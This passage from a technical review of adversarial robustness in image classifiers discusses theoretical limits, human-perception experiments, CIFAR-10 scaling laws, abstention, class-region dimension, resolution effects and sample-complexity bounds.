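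Searches for slowly growing error sets found sets quite unlike the mistakes of real networks. Zhang and Evans use two Gaussian classes to show why. The half-space that grows most slowly lies at the end of one class farthest from the other, where any sensible classifier would be right. They therefore repeated the search, requiring the error set to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. For a classifier with an ordinary error rate of 8% on CIFAR-10, this lowered the estimated maximum robust accuracy at 8/255 from about 90% to about 82%. The best network at the time reached 66%.

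The search found an error set that grows to 18%, which shows that a robust accuracy of 82% is compatible with the condition. A better search might find a set that grows less, so 82% is not a proven limit. Half-spaces improved on the 2019 box search in this way, and Zhang and Evans also used boxes. Their box search gave higher estimates without the condition than with it, so the condition has some effect, but it may account for only part of the drop from 90%.

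The condition is also easy to meet because it applies to an average. If people split evenly on one error in eight and the other errors score 0.06, the average is about 0.18. Most of the set could still be dark photographs that no network would get wrong.

Disagreement about unaltered images explains little of the failure under attack. When Zhang and Evans had one robust network abstain on the 2% of images with scores above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. It could have risen to 60.7% at most, so the network had failed on nearly all of these images, but there were too few of them to raise accuracy much.

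### Human vision as proof that robustness is possible

Human vision seems to counter the inevitability argument. People recognise photographs accurately, and small perturbations don't appear to mislead them. If that is right, a robust classifier exists, and any theorem that rules one out must rest on a false premise about images. Suggala and colleagues appeal to human vision in this way. Elsayed and colleagues say more cautiously that the brain would provide an "existence proof" if people were known to resist adversarial examples.

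The argument is circular if human judgement also defines the correct label. Elsayed and colleagues note that adversarial examples for people would then be impossible, because whatever people answered would be right. They avoid this by testing people who see a picture only briefly and using the judgement of people with unlimited time as the standard.

A more practical objection is that researchers cannot attack people the way they attack networks. In the strongest attacks, they use the network's gradients, which show how its output responds to each pixel value, and try thousands of small adjustments. They test people only with images designed to fool a network, in the hope that these fool people too. A network tested only with images designed to fool a different network would look far more robust than it is.

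In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255 and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two classifiers' labels. On pictures made to put it in disagreement with another classifier, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, although a person's choice matched the majority answer of other participants at least 85% of the time. On pictures made for other classifiers, the same four matched people's choices 65% to 72% of the time.

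The average of 50% follows from the design, since exactly one of two disagreeing classifiers must match each answer. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier usually matched people's answers, but it didn't. A better measure of the general gap between classifiers and people comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

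A person may likewise have weaknesses that only an attack aimed at that person would expose, and Reznik and colleagues leave this open. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* comes closest to such an attack. It fitted networks to individual people's answers, then used the networks to make images intended to steer each person's choice. But the individual fitting improved predictions by only about 2%, so these networks were a poor substitute for access to someone's visual system.

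### Perturbations that affect people

Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by patterns that interrupt visual processing, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps and were designed to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that approximates the blur of the human eye. As a control, they added the same perturbation upside down.

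People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than in the control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, and puts the increase over the control at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect is more than a loss of image quality, because people chose the targeted class more often than chance when neither answer was correct, for example when a picture of an aeroplane was perturbed towards "dog" and the choice was cat or dog.

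With unlimited time, viewers can generally still tell what the pictures show. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. Feedback connections in the brain, which need time to act, may make people more robust. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but attacks designed on networks without feedback may not carry over to them. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and gave people unlimited time. In each of three experiments, almost 400 people saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like a target class, such as "cat". In one experiment, at two brightness steps, they picked the version perturbed towards the target class 52% of the time. A network that the attack had not been designed for did so 85.3% of the time. Even at 16 steps, people still made few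 errors when asked directly what a picture showed. The perturbations therefore slightly influence human judgement without changing the label, as the premise about ε requires.

Earlier evidence on whether people make the same errors as networks is mixed. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a network would give to an adversarial image. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was weak and fell almost to chance once they controlled for superficial clues such as colour and for the choice of images and answers.

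Attacks designed on robust networks have a much stronger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet photographs by up to 30 in ℓ2 distance and recruited 119 people to sort them into nine kinds of animals. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, people chose a label other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations from an ordinary network and random noise of the same size hardly affected their choices. Showing the pictures for longer, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

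A simple model in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) suggests why an attacker has to change what people see to fool a robust classifier, but not an ordinary one. In the model, each input has one feature that nearly always matches the human label and many others that are only weakly related to it. An ordinary classifier relies on the weak features together, so an attacker can fool it by shifting all of them slightly, and people ignore these shifts. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attacker has to change that feature, and people see the change.

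The budget of 30 isn't directly comparable to the 0.5 used for CIFAR-10, because these images have far more pixel values (150,528). The typical change to each value is about 20 brightness steps. The result shows that human judgement, like a network's, can be stable under random noise and unstable under chosen changes of the same size. It doesn't show that people fail at the customary ImageNet budget of 4/255, because the perturbation is about five times as long as the longest change that budget allows. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed roughly twice the perturbation that a similar robust network did for the same drop in accuracy.

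Noise raises another difficulty for the argument from human vision. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theorem by Ford and colleagues about noisy images that applies to any classifier, human or machine. Suppose a person mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph when the noise has a typical length of 30, the level at which Gaziv and colleagues found people robust. Half of the noisy copies would then lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.18 of a mislabeled one, which typically means changing each pixel value by about an eighth of a brightness step. For that distance to exceed 6, the person's error rate on noisy copies would have to be below 10^(−1,300).

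This conclusion need not apply to people, because the theorem treats a classifier as a fixed function of the image. Someone who misreads a picture through a lapse of attention may read it correctly a minute later, so there is no fixed set of misread images for an attacker to reach. But a person therefore differs from the deterministic networks that the theorems describe, which weakens the claim that human vision refutes the theorems.

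It is unclear whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled people or changed the true labels. The labels changed if the standard is the viewers' own judgement, but the viewers were wrong if it is the original photograph. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that an attack that misleads people with unlimited time would need some source of truth other than what people see.

### A human ceiling for CIFAR-10

The fullest test of the label premise at the customary budget comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had stalled, and began by measuring how it improves with scale. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on 5 million to 100 million artificial images from generators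 of varying quality. They then fitted the loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce, to the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Worse artificial images raise both B and E.

As computing power increases, the formula implies that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate as each other, provided the artificial images are good. Earlier networks were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this with a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59% robust accuracy. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% with the same amount of training computation. Their largest network reached 73.71%.

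The formula also predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with perfect artificial images and unlimited computing power. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

To find out what caused the plateau, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images. If they had also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

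The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one judge did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the judges agreed on the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown. The judges could not clearly identify anything in the other invalid images.

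Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the human shortfall of nearly ten points to invalid images, but three or four of those points were there before the attack. The three people's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, so they must have missed roughly 11% to 15% of the originals.

The match between the predicted plateau and human accuracy, both near 90%, is also weaker evidence than it looks. The plateau is an extrapolation from training runs of about 10^21 operations to runs a billion times larger, and two versions of the formula gave E values of 0.48 and 0.52. The human figure comes from three judges who worked on the project, looking at images designed to fool one network.

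The 90% ceiling applies only to networks that label images as people do, so it does not limit the benchmark score. RobustBench counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label, whether or not people still see that class in the altered image. CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far enough apart that a network could score 100%. Like the MNIST network with the proven guarantee, such a network would keep the original label on some images that people had come to read differently.

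An attacker may be able to make more than 7% of the images unrecognisable. AutoAttack searches for images that the network misclassifies, and it produced the invalid ones by accident. An attacker who set out to change the human label would probably find more, as Tramèr and colleagues did on MNIST. Participants in the study did not judge the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly, so some of those could also be invalid.

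Robust accuracy has hardly improved since 2024. Bunzel counted 98 networks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks in July 2026, none of them published after 2024. The best published figures for networks without random components are about 74% to 75%, some 15 points below the human estimate. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test raises the score of Bartoldson's network to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the difference stays at 17 points. The network failed on 1,902 attacked images that still passed as valid, 19% of the test set, and doubts about the correct label can't explain those failures.

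## The regions a network assigns to each class, and the effect of resolution

The most robust CIFAR-10 networks fail on many attacked photographs that people can still recognize, and no property of photographs measured so far makes these failures unavoidable. The cause may be how networks divide up the pixel cube. An ordinary classifier labels every point of the cube, although photographs occupy almost none of it. A network may therefore label a vast region "cat" even though nearly all of that region consists of images that look like static. The class-volume form of the inevitability argument depends on these regions, which training can change.

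### Classifiers that may answer "don't know"

Shafahi and colleagues point out that a classifier could escape their theorem by refusing to label most of the cube. It could label only points close to real images and answer "don't know" everywhere else. An attacker who pushes a cat picture out of the cat region would then usually land in the "don't know" region rather than in another class. They argue that the attack has still done damage, because the classifier no longer recognises the cat. How much that matters depends on the use. A bank can have a clerk read the occasional cheque that its classifier can't, but this is no longer practical if an attacker can make every cheque unreadable to the classifier.

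Letting a classifier refuse altered images without penalty helps less than it seems, as Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Tramèr counts a classifier as robust on an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every change of size up to ε, either gives the right label or refuses to answer. Refusing the original counts as an error. One can use any such classifier to build another that never refuses and is robust to changes of up to ε/2.

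The new classifier copies the old one wherever the old one gives a label. Where the old one gives none, the new one searches within ε/2 of the input for a point that the old one labels, and uses that label. Suppose an attacker has moved an image x by at most ε/2. The search always finds a labelled point, because x itself is within ε/2 of the input. Any labelled point it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so it has the right label. For a large network the search would take far too long in practice, but a limit that holds for every possible classifier applies even to one this slow.

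Any limit that holds for all ordinary classifiers at a budget of ε/2 therefore also holds, at a budget of ε, for all classifiers that may refuse to classify an input. Allowing refusal at most doubles the budget an attacker needs. For a class spread evenly over the cube, the pixel-cube theorem's 99.3% guarantee at ε = 1 becomes the same guarantee at ε = 2. For photographs, the theorem is vacuous even when refusal is not allowed.

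Tramèr used the result to check 14 published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A detector that reaches 90% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies an ordinary classifier that reaches 90% at 4/255. The best result at 4/255 without extra training data was then about 79%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far better than any known, and later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

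Tramèr's scoring does not penalise a classifier for refusing an image that has hardly changed. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes a penalty that is highest for refusing an unaltered image and never rises as the perturbation grows. One version penalises refusal as heavily as a wrong label for perturbations up to a chosen fraction of ε, and not at all beyond it. If that fraction is one, refusing is no better than guessing, and Shafahi and colleagues' reply holds in full. The attacker may also target the confidence score that the classifier uses to decide when to refuse. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) describes a training method that penalises changes in that score under attack.

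The option to abstain can matter much more against other attackers. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) considers an attacker who can change the features a network computes from an image by any amount, but only within a small random set of directions. Every classifier that must always answer fails against this attacker, however well behaved the data, but one that can abstain can do well if the classes are far enough apart in a high-dimensional feature space. This result doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, which applies only to changes of limited size.

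### How many dimensions a class region spans

Salvatore and colleagues argue that adversarial examples arise because a network's class regions spread in far too many directions. They study the confident region of a class, which is the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they start from random static and repeatedly adjust the pixels until the probability of the class passes 0.9. They then compute the participation ratio of the samples, which measures how many directions share the variance.

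| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio of a confident region | Participation ratio of real images of a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" at 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

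CLIP scores how well an image matches a piece of text, so each of its regions contains the images it scores as close matches to a caption. The regions for a caption of random letters and a caption about a bedroom had about the same dimension, and samples from both looked like static.

Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues infer that the cat region fills so much of the cube that every dog picture lies close to it. They illustrate this with a model in which the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid at a random place in the cube. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is roughly

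(n − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where n is the number of pixel values and R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's half-lengths. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, since two random points in the cube differ by 1/6 in mean square along each. The second term is whatever distance remains in the other directions after subtracting the ellipsoid's own radius. In simulations with n = 3,072 and half-lengths between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low d to about 50 at full dimension. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

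The model depends on size as much as on dimension. If R is close to zero, the two terms add up to n/6, or 512, whatever d is. A region 0.01 units wide in all 3,072 directions has full dimension, yet it is as far from a random image as another random image is. Even the large ellipsoid is too far away to explain real attacks, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is 14 times the usual ℓ2 perturbation limit for CIFAR-10.

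Volume gives a stronger result than dimension, and it needs no ellipsoid. By the inequality behind the pixel-cube theorem, if a network assigns a tenth of the cube to a class, 99% of the cube lies within 1.44 of that class. For a class with a millionth of the cube, the distance is still only 2.9. This is true of every network, but almost all of the cube is static, and photographs could all fall in the remaining 1%. Salvatore and colleagues measured distances to the truck class and found that photographs of other things were slightly closer to it than static was, across networks of varying robustness. Photographs therefore seem to be no safer than static for trained networks, though no theorem requires this.

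### Dimension and robust accuracy in 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had confident regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random static. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. In one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, samples from three regions with participation ratios of 80 to 140 were recognisable as a deer, a dog and a horse. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

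The comparison with real images is unfair because a set of photographs is much smaller than the set of inputs that people would accept as a cat. If each pixel value in a cat photograph can change by up to 8/255, people would still call nearly all the resulting images a cat, and together these images extend in all 3,072 directions. A perfectly robust classifier would have to label them all "cat" too. Robustness therefore requires a region of full dimension, and finding one is not evidence that a network lacks robustness.

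The participation ratio is less sensitive to such thin layers, but larger changes raise it. People would probably still see a cat if a 16 × 16 picture of one sat in the middle of a 32 × 32 frame of static. If the pictures have a participation ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per pixel value, the frame raises the ratio to about 230, close to the figure for the most robust networks. Nobody has sampled the full set of inputs that people accept, so the size of the gap between people and networks is unknown.

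The sampling method also inflates the figure for ordinary networks. Salvatore and colleagues, who used up to a million samples, report a participation ratio of about 3,060, and a million samples of pure static would have a ratio of about 3,063. The search starts from static with a total variance of 256, so if it reaches the region after a move with a squared length near zero, the samples must keep nearly all of that variance. Dimension and distance are then partly the same measurement, so the correlation between them is weaker evidence than it looks. The figure of 250 for robust networks is informative, because there the search moved the images a long way.

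The 0.9 threshold also excludes typical photographs of a class from a robust network's confident region, because robust networks typically give their correct answers on test images a probability of only 60% to 70%. Ordinary networks often give 95% or more. Rescaling a network's probabilities without changing which class ranks first alters the confident region but not the labels, so the adversarial examples stay the same.

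An earlier study with two of the same researchers, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found a correlation in the opposite direction. The researchers took random flat slices through the cube and searched each slice for an image that the network would assign to a chosen class. The region's dimension is higher if the search succeeds in slices with fewer dimensions. CIFAR-10 regions again had dimensions above 3,000. Higher dimension was correlated with more training data, wider networks, better accuracy, and better performance on noisy and otherwise corrupted images. The exception was averaging the answers of several networks, which improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

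Fort and colleagues measured robustness to random corruption rather than to attacks, and they estimated dimension differently, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. Together, they show that lower dimension doesn't always mean greater robustness. In the 2026 study, a network with 43.21% robust accuracy had regions with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can be considerably robust even when its regions have high dimension.

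The correlation also does not show what causes what. Adversarial training could make a network robust and shrink its confident regions as a side effect. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its regions. Training one that way and then attacking it would test causation directly.

If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the cause is a property of the network that better training could change, rather than the number of pixels or the dimension of the data. Their explanation therefore differs from the inevitability argument.

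### Enlarging images without adding detail

The inevitability theorems suggest that larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on enlarged MNIST, in which each original pixel becomes a b × b block of identical pixels. They proved that enlargement leaves the fundamental limit unchanged. If every classifier of the original digits has adversarial examples within ℓ2 distance ε for some share of a class, then every classifier of the enlarged digits has them within bε for the same share. The converse is also true.

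In one direction of the proof, copying each pixel b² times multiplies every ℓ2 distance by b, so a change of size ε to a small digit becomes a change of size bε to the large one. In the other direction, a classifier of large digits can average each b × b block to a single pixel and apply a classifier of small digits. Averaging cuts the ℓ2 length of any change by a factor of at least b. The large digit also has b² times as many pixels, so the mean squared error an attacker needs stays the same.

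Only some trained networks behaved this way. With ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool. With adversarial training, they followed the theorem, and each doubling of the image's width doubled the ℓ2 change needed for the same damage. Shafahi and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained networks were close to the fundamental limit. But any network that learns to average the blocks would scale in the same way, even if it were far from the limit.

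They also compared MNIST digits at 56 × 56, which have 3,136 pixel values, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, so the number of pixels alone can't explain the difference.

### Networks trained at four resolutions

Real photographs contain more detail at higher resolutions, so enlarged MNIST is a special case. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large photographs and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each of the three datasets used in their localisation measurements, they trained four network designs at each resolution, once with no defence and once with each of three defences, for a total of 192 networks. They searched for the smallest change to each correctly labelled image that fooled the network, and recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of the attacks succeeded.

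The next table gives results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions. Errors are in millionths, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The last two columns give the equivalent ℓ2 lengths.

| Dataset | Error at 64 × 64 | Error at 400 × 400 | Fall | ℓ2 length at 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length at 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30 | 316 | 56.8 | 6-fold | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| VegSeed | 667 | 43.2 | 15-fold | 2.9 | 4.6 |
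| ResynthDB | 71.1 | 3.08 | 23-fold | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Per pixel, the larger images are much easier to attack. The total ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool these networks is somewhat greater, because a 400 × 400 image has 39 times as many pixel values. That length would have grown 6.25-fold if robustness had scaled as it does for enlarged MNIST. For some weaker networks, even the total length fell. For an undefended ResNet-50 on ResynthDB, it went from about 0.29 to 0.16.

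Both results can hold because the theorem concerns the best possible classifier and the experiments concern trained ones. The averaging half of the proof also works for real photographs. The best 64 × 64 network can classify a larger photograph after each block of pixels is averaged down to one. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so an attacker needs at least as large an error as at 64 × 64. Measured by mean squared error, the fundamental limit on robustness therefore can't get worse as resolution rises.

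On Food-30, shrinking the 400 × 400 photographs first should raise the necessary error from about 57 millionths back to roughly 316 millionths. The match would be approximate, because 400 is not a multiple of 64 and the researchers shrank their images by a slightly different method. Shrinking would also reduce accuracy somewhat, since the low-resolution networks typically made more ordinary mistakes. The table does not show this loss because its measure covers only images that the network labels correctly.

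### Why trained networks lose robustness at higher resolution

Part of the fall for adversarially trained networks may come from the training settings. The training attack took up to 200 steps of size 0.01 at every resolution. If that is the ℓ2 length of each step, as is usual for this attack, no training image moved by an ℓ2 distance of more than 2. A change of that length has a mean squared error 39 times smaller at 400 × 400 than at 64 × 64, so the networks trained on larger images faced much weaker attacks per pixel. But undefended networks also became easier to fool, so the training settings can't be the whole explanation.

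Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trace the effect to the network's random initial weights. They proved that, for a fixed change per pixel, the effect on an untrained network's output grows as the square root of the number of pixels. A 39-fold increase in pixels would then reduce the necessary mean squared error 39-fold and leave the necessary ℓ2 length unchanged. The most robust networks in the table did better than this, but not as well as the averaging classifier would. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own experiments, the dependence on size persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, but faded when they penalised steep responses to the input strongly enough.

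Two other experiments separate the effect of the number of pixels from that of the picture's content. Haldar and colleagues trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet photographs at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. Vulnerability rose with resolution while the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images stayed the same. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) reports attacks on networks that receive 32 × 32 pictures enlarged to at least 224 × 224. Attacks were harder when restricted to the small picture's pixels than when they could alter every pixel of the enlargement. Altering the enlargement also allows changes within the area of a single original pixel, which averaging would largely remove.

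Higher resolution doesn't always reduce robustness. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) adversarially trained networks on 224 × 224 photographs and found that robust accuracy improved when they tested on larger versions. They describe this as surprising, because they kept the ℓ∞ budget fixed, which makes the attack stronger at higher resolution. The result is consistent with the view that resolution adds useful information as well as room for attack, and that training determines which effect is larger. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether their trend comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

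### Noise around a single photograph

Nobody knows the concentration function of photographs in general, but the noisy copies of a single photograph follow a Gaussian distribution. Ford and colleagues' theorem about such copies is therefore a concentration result that applies to real photographs without any assumption about density, intrinsic dimension or the distance between classes. The theorem gives a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) for an error rate μ in noise of standard deviation σ.

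The theorem also covers refusals, because its proof uses only the probability of the error set, and that set can include every noisy copy on which a classifier answers "don't know". If the classifier refuses 1% of the copies at σ = 0.1, an attacker can force a refusal on at least half of all the copies with an ℓ2 change of 0.23. This bound makes Shafahi and colleagues' reply precise, at least for noisy pictures.

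The formula also helps explain the effect of resolution, because it does not include the number of pixels. Suppose a network errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, both at 64 × 64 and at 400 × 400. The guaranteed distance is then 0.23 at both resolutions, so the mean squared error an attacker needs to reach an error from half of the copies may be 39 times smaller at the higher one. To rule out this decrease, the guaranteed distance at 400 × 400 would have to be about 1.45, which would require the network to err on fewer than one noisy copy in 10^47.

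A classifier that averages the large image down to 64 × 64 achieves this automatically. Averaging 39 independent noise values cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 6.25, so the classifier reaches a 1% error rate only when the noise on the large image is 6.25 times as strong as it would need to be on a 64 × 64 image. A network whose error rate in noise stays constant as its input grows is not using the extra pixels to cancel the noise, and the theorem implies that it has nearby errors.

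## Limits from data, network size and training

A robust classifier of photographs may well exist, but training has not produced one. Theorists have tried to explain this by the number of training images, the size of the network, and which network gradient descent reaches when many fit the data equally well. Their results avoid some premises of the inevitability argument but require new assumptions about the data, most of which do not describe photographs well.

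### Learning from few examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that a learner can need far more examples to be robust than to be accurate. In their model, an example of class y, either 1 or −1, equals yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is an unknown list of d numbers of typical size 1. The noise has the same standard deviation σ in every value, and it can be much larger than the signal because σ can be as high as a constant times d^(1/4).

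A single example x with label y is enough to classify ordinary inputs accurately. The learner sets w = yx and labels each new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. The parts of w and x′ that come from θ contribute d to this score, while most of the noise cancels. With d = 3,072 and σ = 4.5, the contribution from θ is 3,072 and the remaining noise has a standard deviation of about 1,150, so the classifier mislabels about 0.4% of inputs.

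An attacker who can change every value by ε can lower the score by ε·Σ|wᵢ|. After one example, w is mostly noise and Σ|wᵢ| is about 3.7 times 3,072, so a change of 0.27 per value cancels the signal. Averaging several examples reduces the noise in w. The table shows the calculation for a θ whose entries are all 1 or −1.

| Training examples | Errors without attack | Failures at ε = 0.25 | Failures at ε = 0.5 |
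|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 42% | 99% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 29% |
| 20 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.02% |

A classifier that used the true θ would almost never fail at ε = 0.5, so the only obstacle is a lack of data. In general, averaging works once the number of examples reaches a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method fails on nearly half of all inputs with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples.

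In the proof, θ is drawn at random and the learner estimates it from n examples. The best estimate is a list z with entries of typical size √(n/(σ² + n)). Given only those examples, the learner should expect new inputs from the two classes to be centred on z and −z. An attacker who shifts both centres to zero makes the classes indistinguishable to the learner, and when n is small, z is small enough for that shift to fit within the attacker's budget. The two classes of static described earlier become indistinguishable in the same way, but because their true averages are too close together rather than because the learner doesn't know them well enough.

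The proven limit is weak for inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image. With σ = 4.5, the largest entry of z after one example is typically about 0.8, so the theorem does not rule out learning from a single example at ε = 0.5. It proves that ten examples are too few at this ε only once inputs have about 10 million values.

The model also assumes independent noise in every value, so the objection from low intrinsic dimension applies here too. If the noise varied along only 20 directions, the learner could identify those directions from two dozen examples and then determine the part of θ outside them exactly.

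Schmidt and colleagues also showed that the number of examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the distribution. In their second model, every value is either −1 or 1, like black and white pixels, and matches the class template slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each value to the nearer of −1 and 1 undoes any change smaller than 1, and then one example is enough. Building such rounding into networks greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on data and robustness and found that most of the theory rests on similarly simple models.

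### What more images did for CIFAR-10

In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of test images correctly. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small to train a standard network robustly.

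Later work supports the idea that more training images help, but not that the original 50,000 contain too little information. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports 70.69% robust accuracy at 8/255 using images from a diffusion model and no outside dataset, which beat earlier networks trained on additional real photographs. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 can't add information about photographs that CIFAR-10 lacks. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound covers every use of a sample, including training a generator on it first. The original images were therefore enough for about 71%, and the low 2018 figure came from how the training used them.

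The gains from generated images are slowing. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to respond gradually to changes in their input, reports that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises by about 5% with each doubling of the training set. Certified accuracy counts only correctly classified images for which it is proven that no change within the budget alters the network's answer. According to the review, this growth is unlikely to continue indefinitely, and the scaling laws of Bartoldson and colleagues also predict a plateau. Other uses of the generator have added little so far. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), having networks also learn from a diffusion model's internal representations of images raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% in one comparison.

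### The number of parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a limit from the size of the network. They measure robustness by the network's Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which its output can change. Suppose there are n training examples with d values each, scaled to a typical length of about 1, and the labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain some random noise. If a network with p parameters fits these labels more closely than the noise level, then, apart from constants and logarithms,

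L ≥ √(nd/p).

About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but L is then about √d. Keeping L near 1 takes about n·d parameters.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which is concentration of measure restated for functions. For every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t,

P(|f(x) − average of f| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−dt²/(2cL²)),

where c is a constant that does not grow with d. A smooth function must therefore be nearly constant on almost all inputs.

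The proof starts with one function, fixed before anyone draws the data, and random labels of 1 and −1. Because the function is nearly constant, it can't be close to 1 on many inputs and close to −1 on many others. At least one of these outcomes has probability at most about e^(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters behaves roughly like e^p separate functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L².

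Bubeck and Sellke's argument fails without label noise, because the family might happen to contain a smooth and perfect classifier. Real labels contain mistakes, but a network need not fit them, and Bubeck and Sellke point out that their conclusion does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. The law also has little bearing on training runs that use each image only once, as in the scaling-law experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, because such networks have hardly any chance to memorise noise.

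A further weakness is that L is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data with an exponentially small average squared slope, so a network can have a large L and still be flat around nearly every image. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (2024), which extends the law to other measures of error, adds that applications usually need robustness on new inputs, not a smooth fit to the training data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) tries to connect these two properties.

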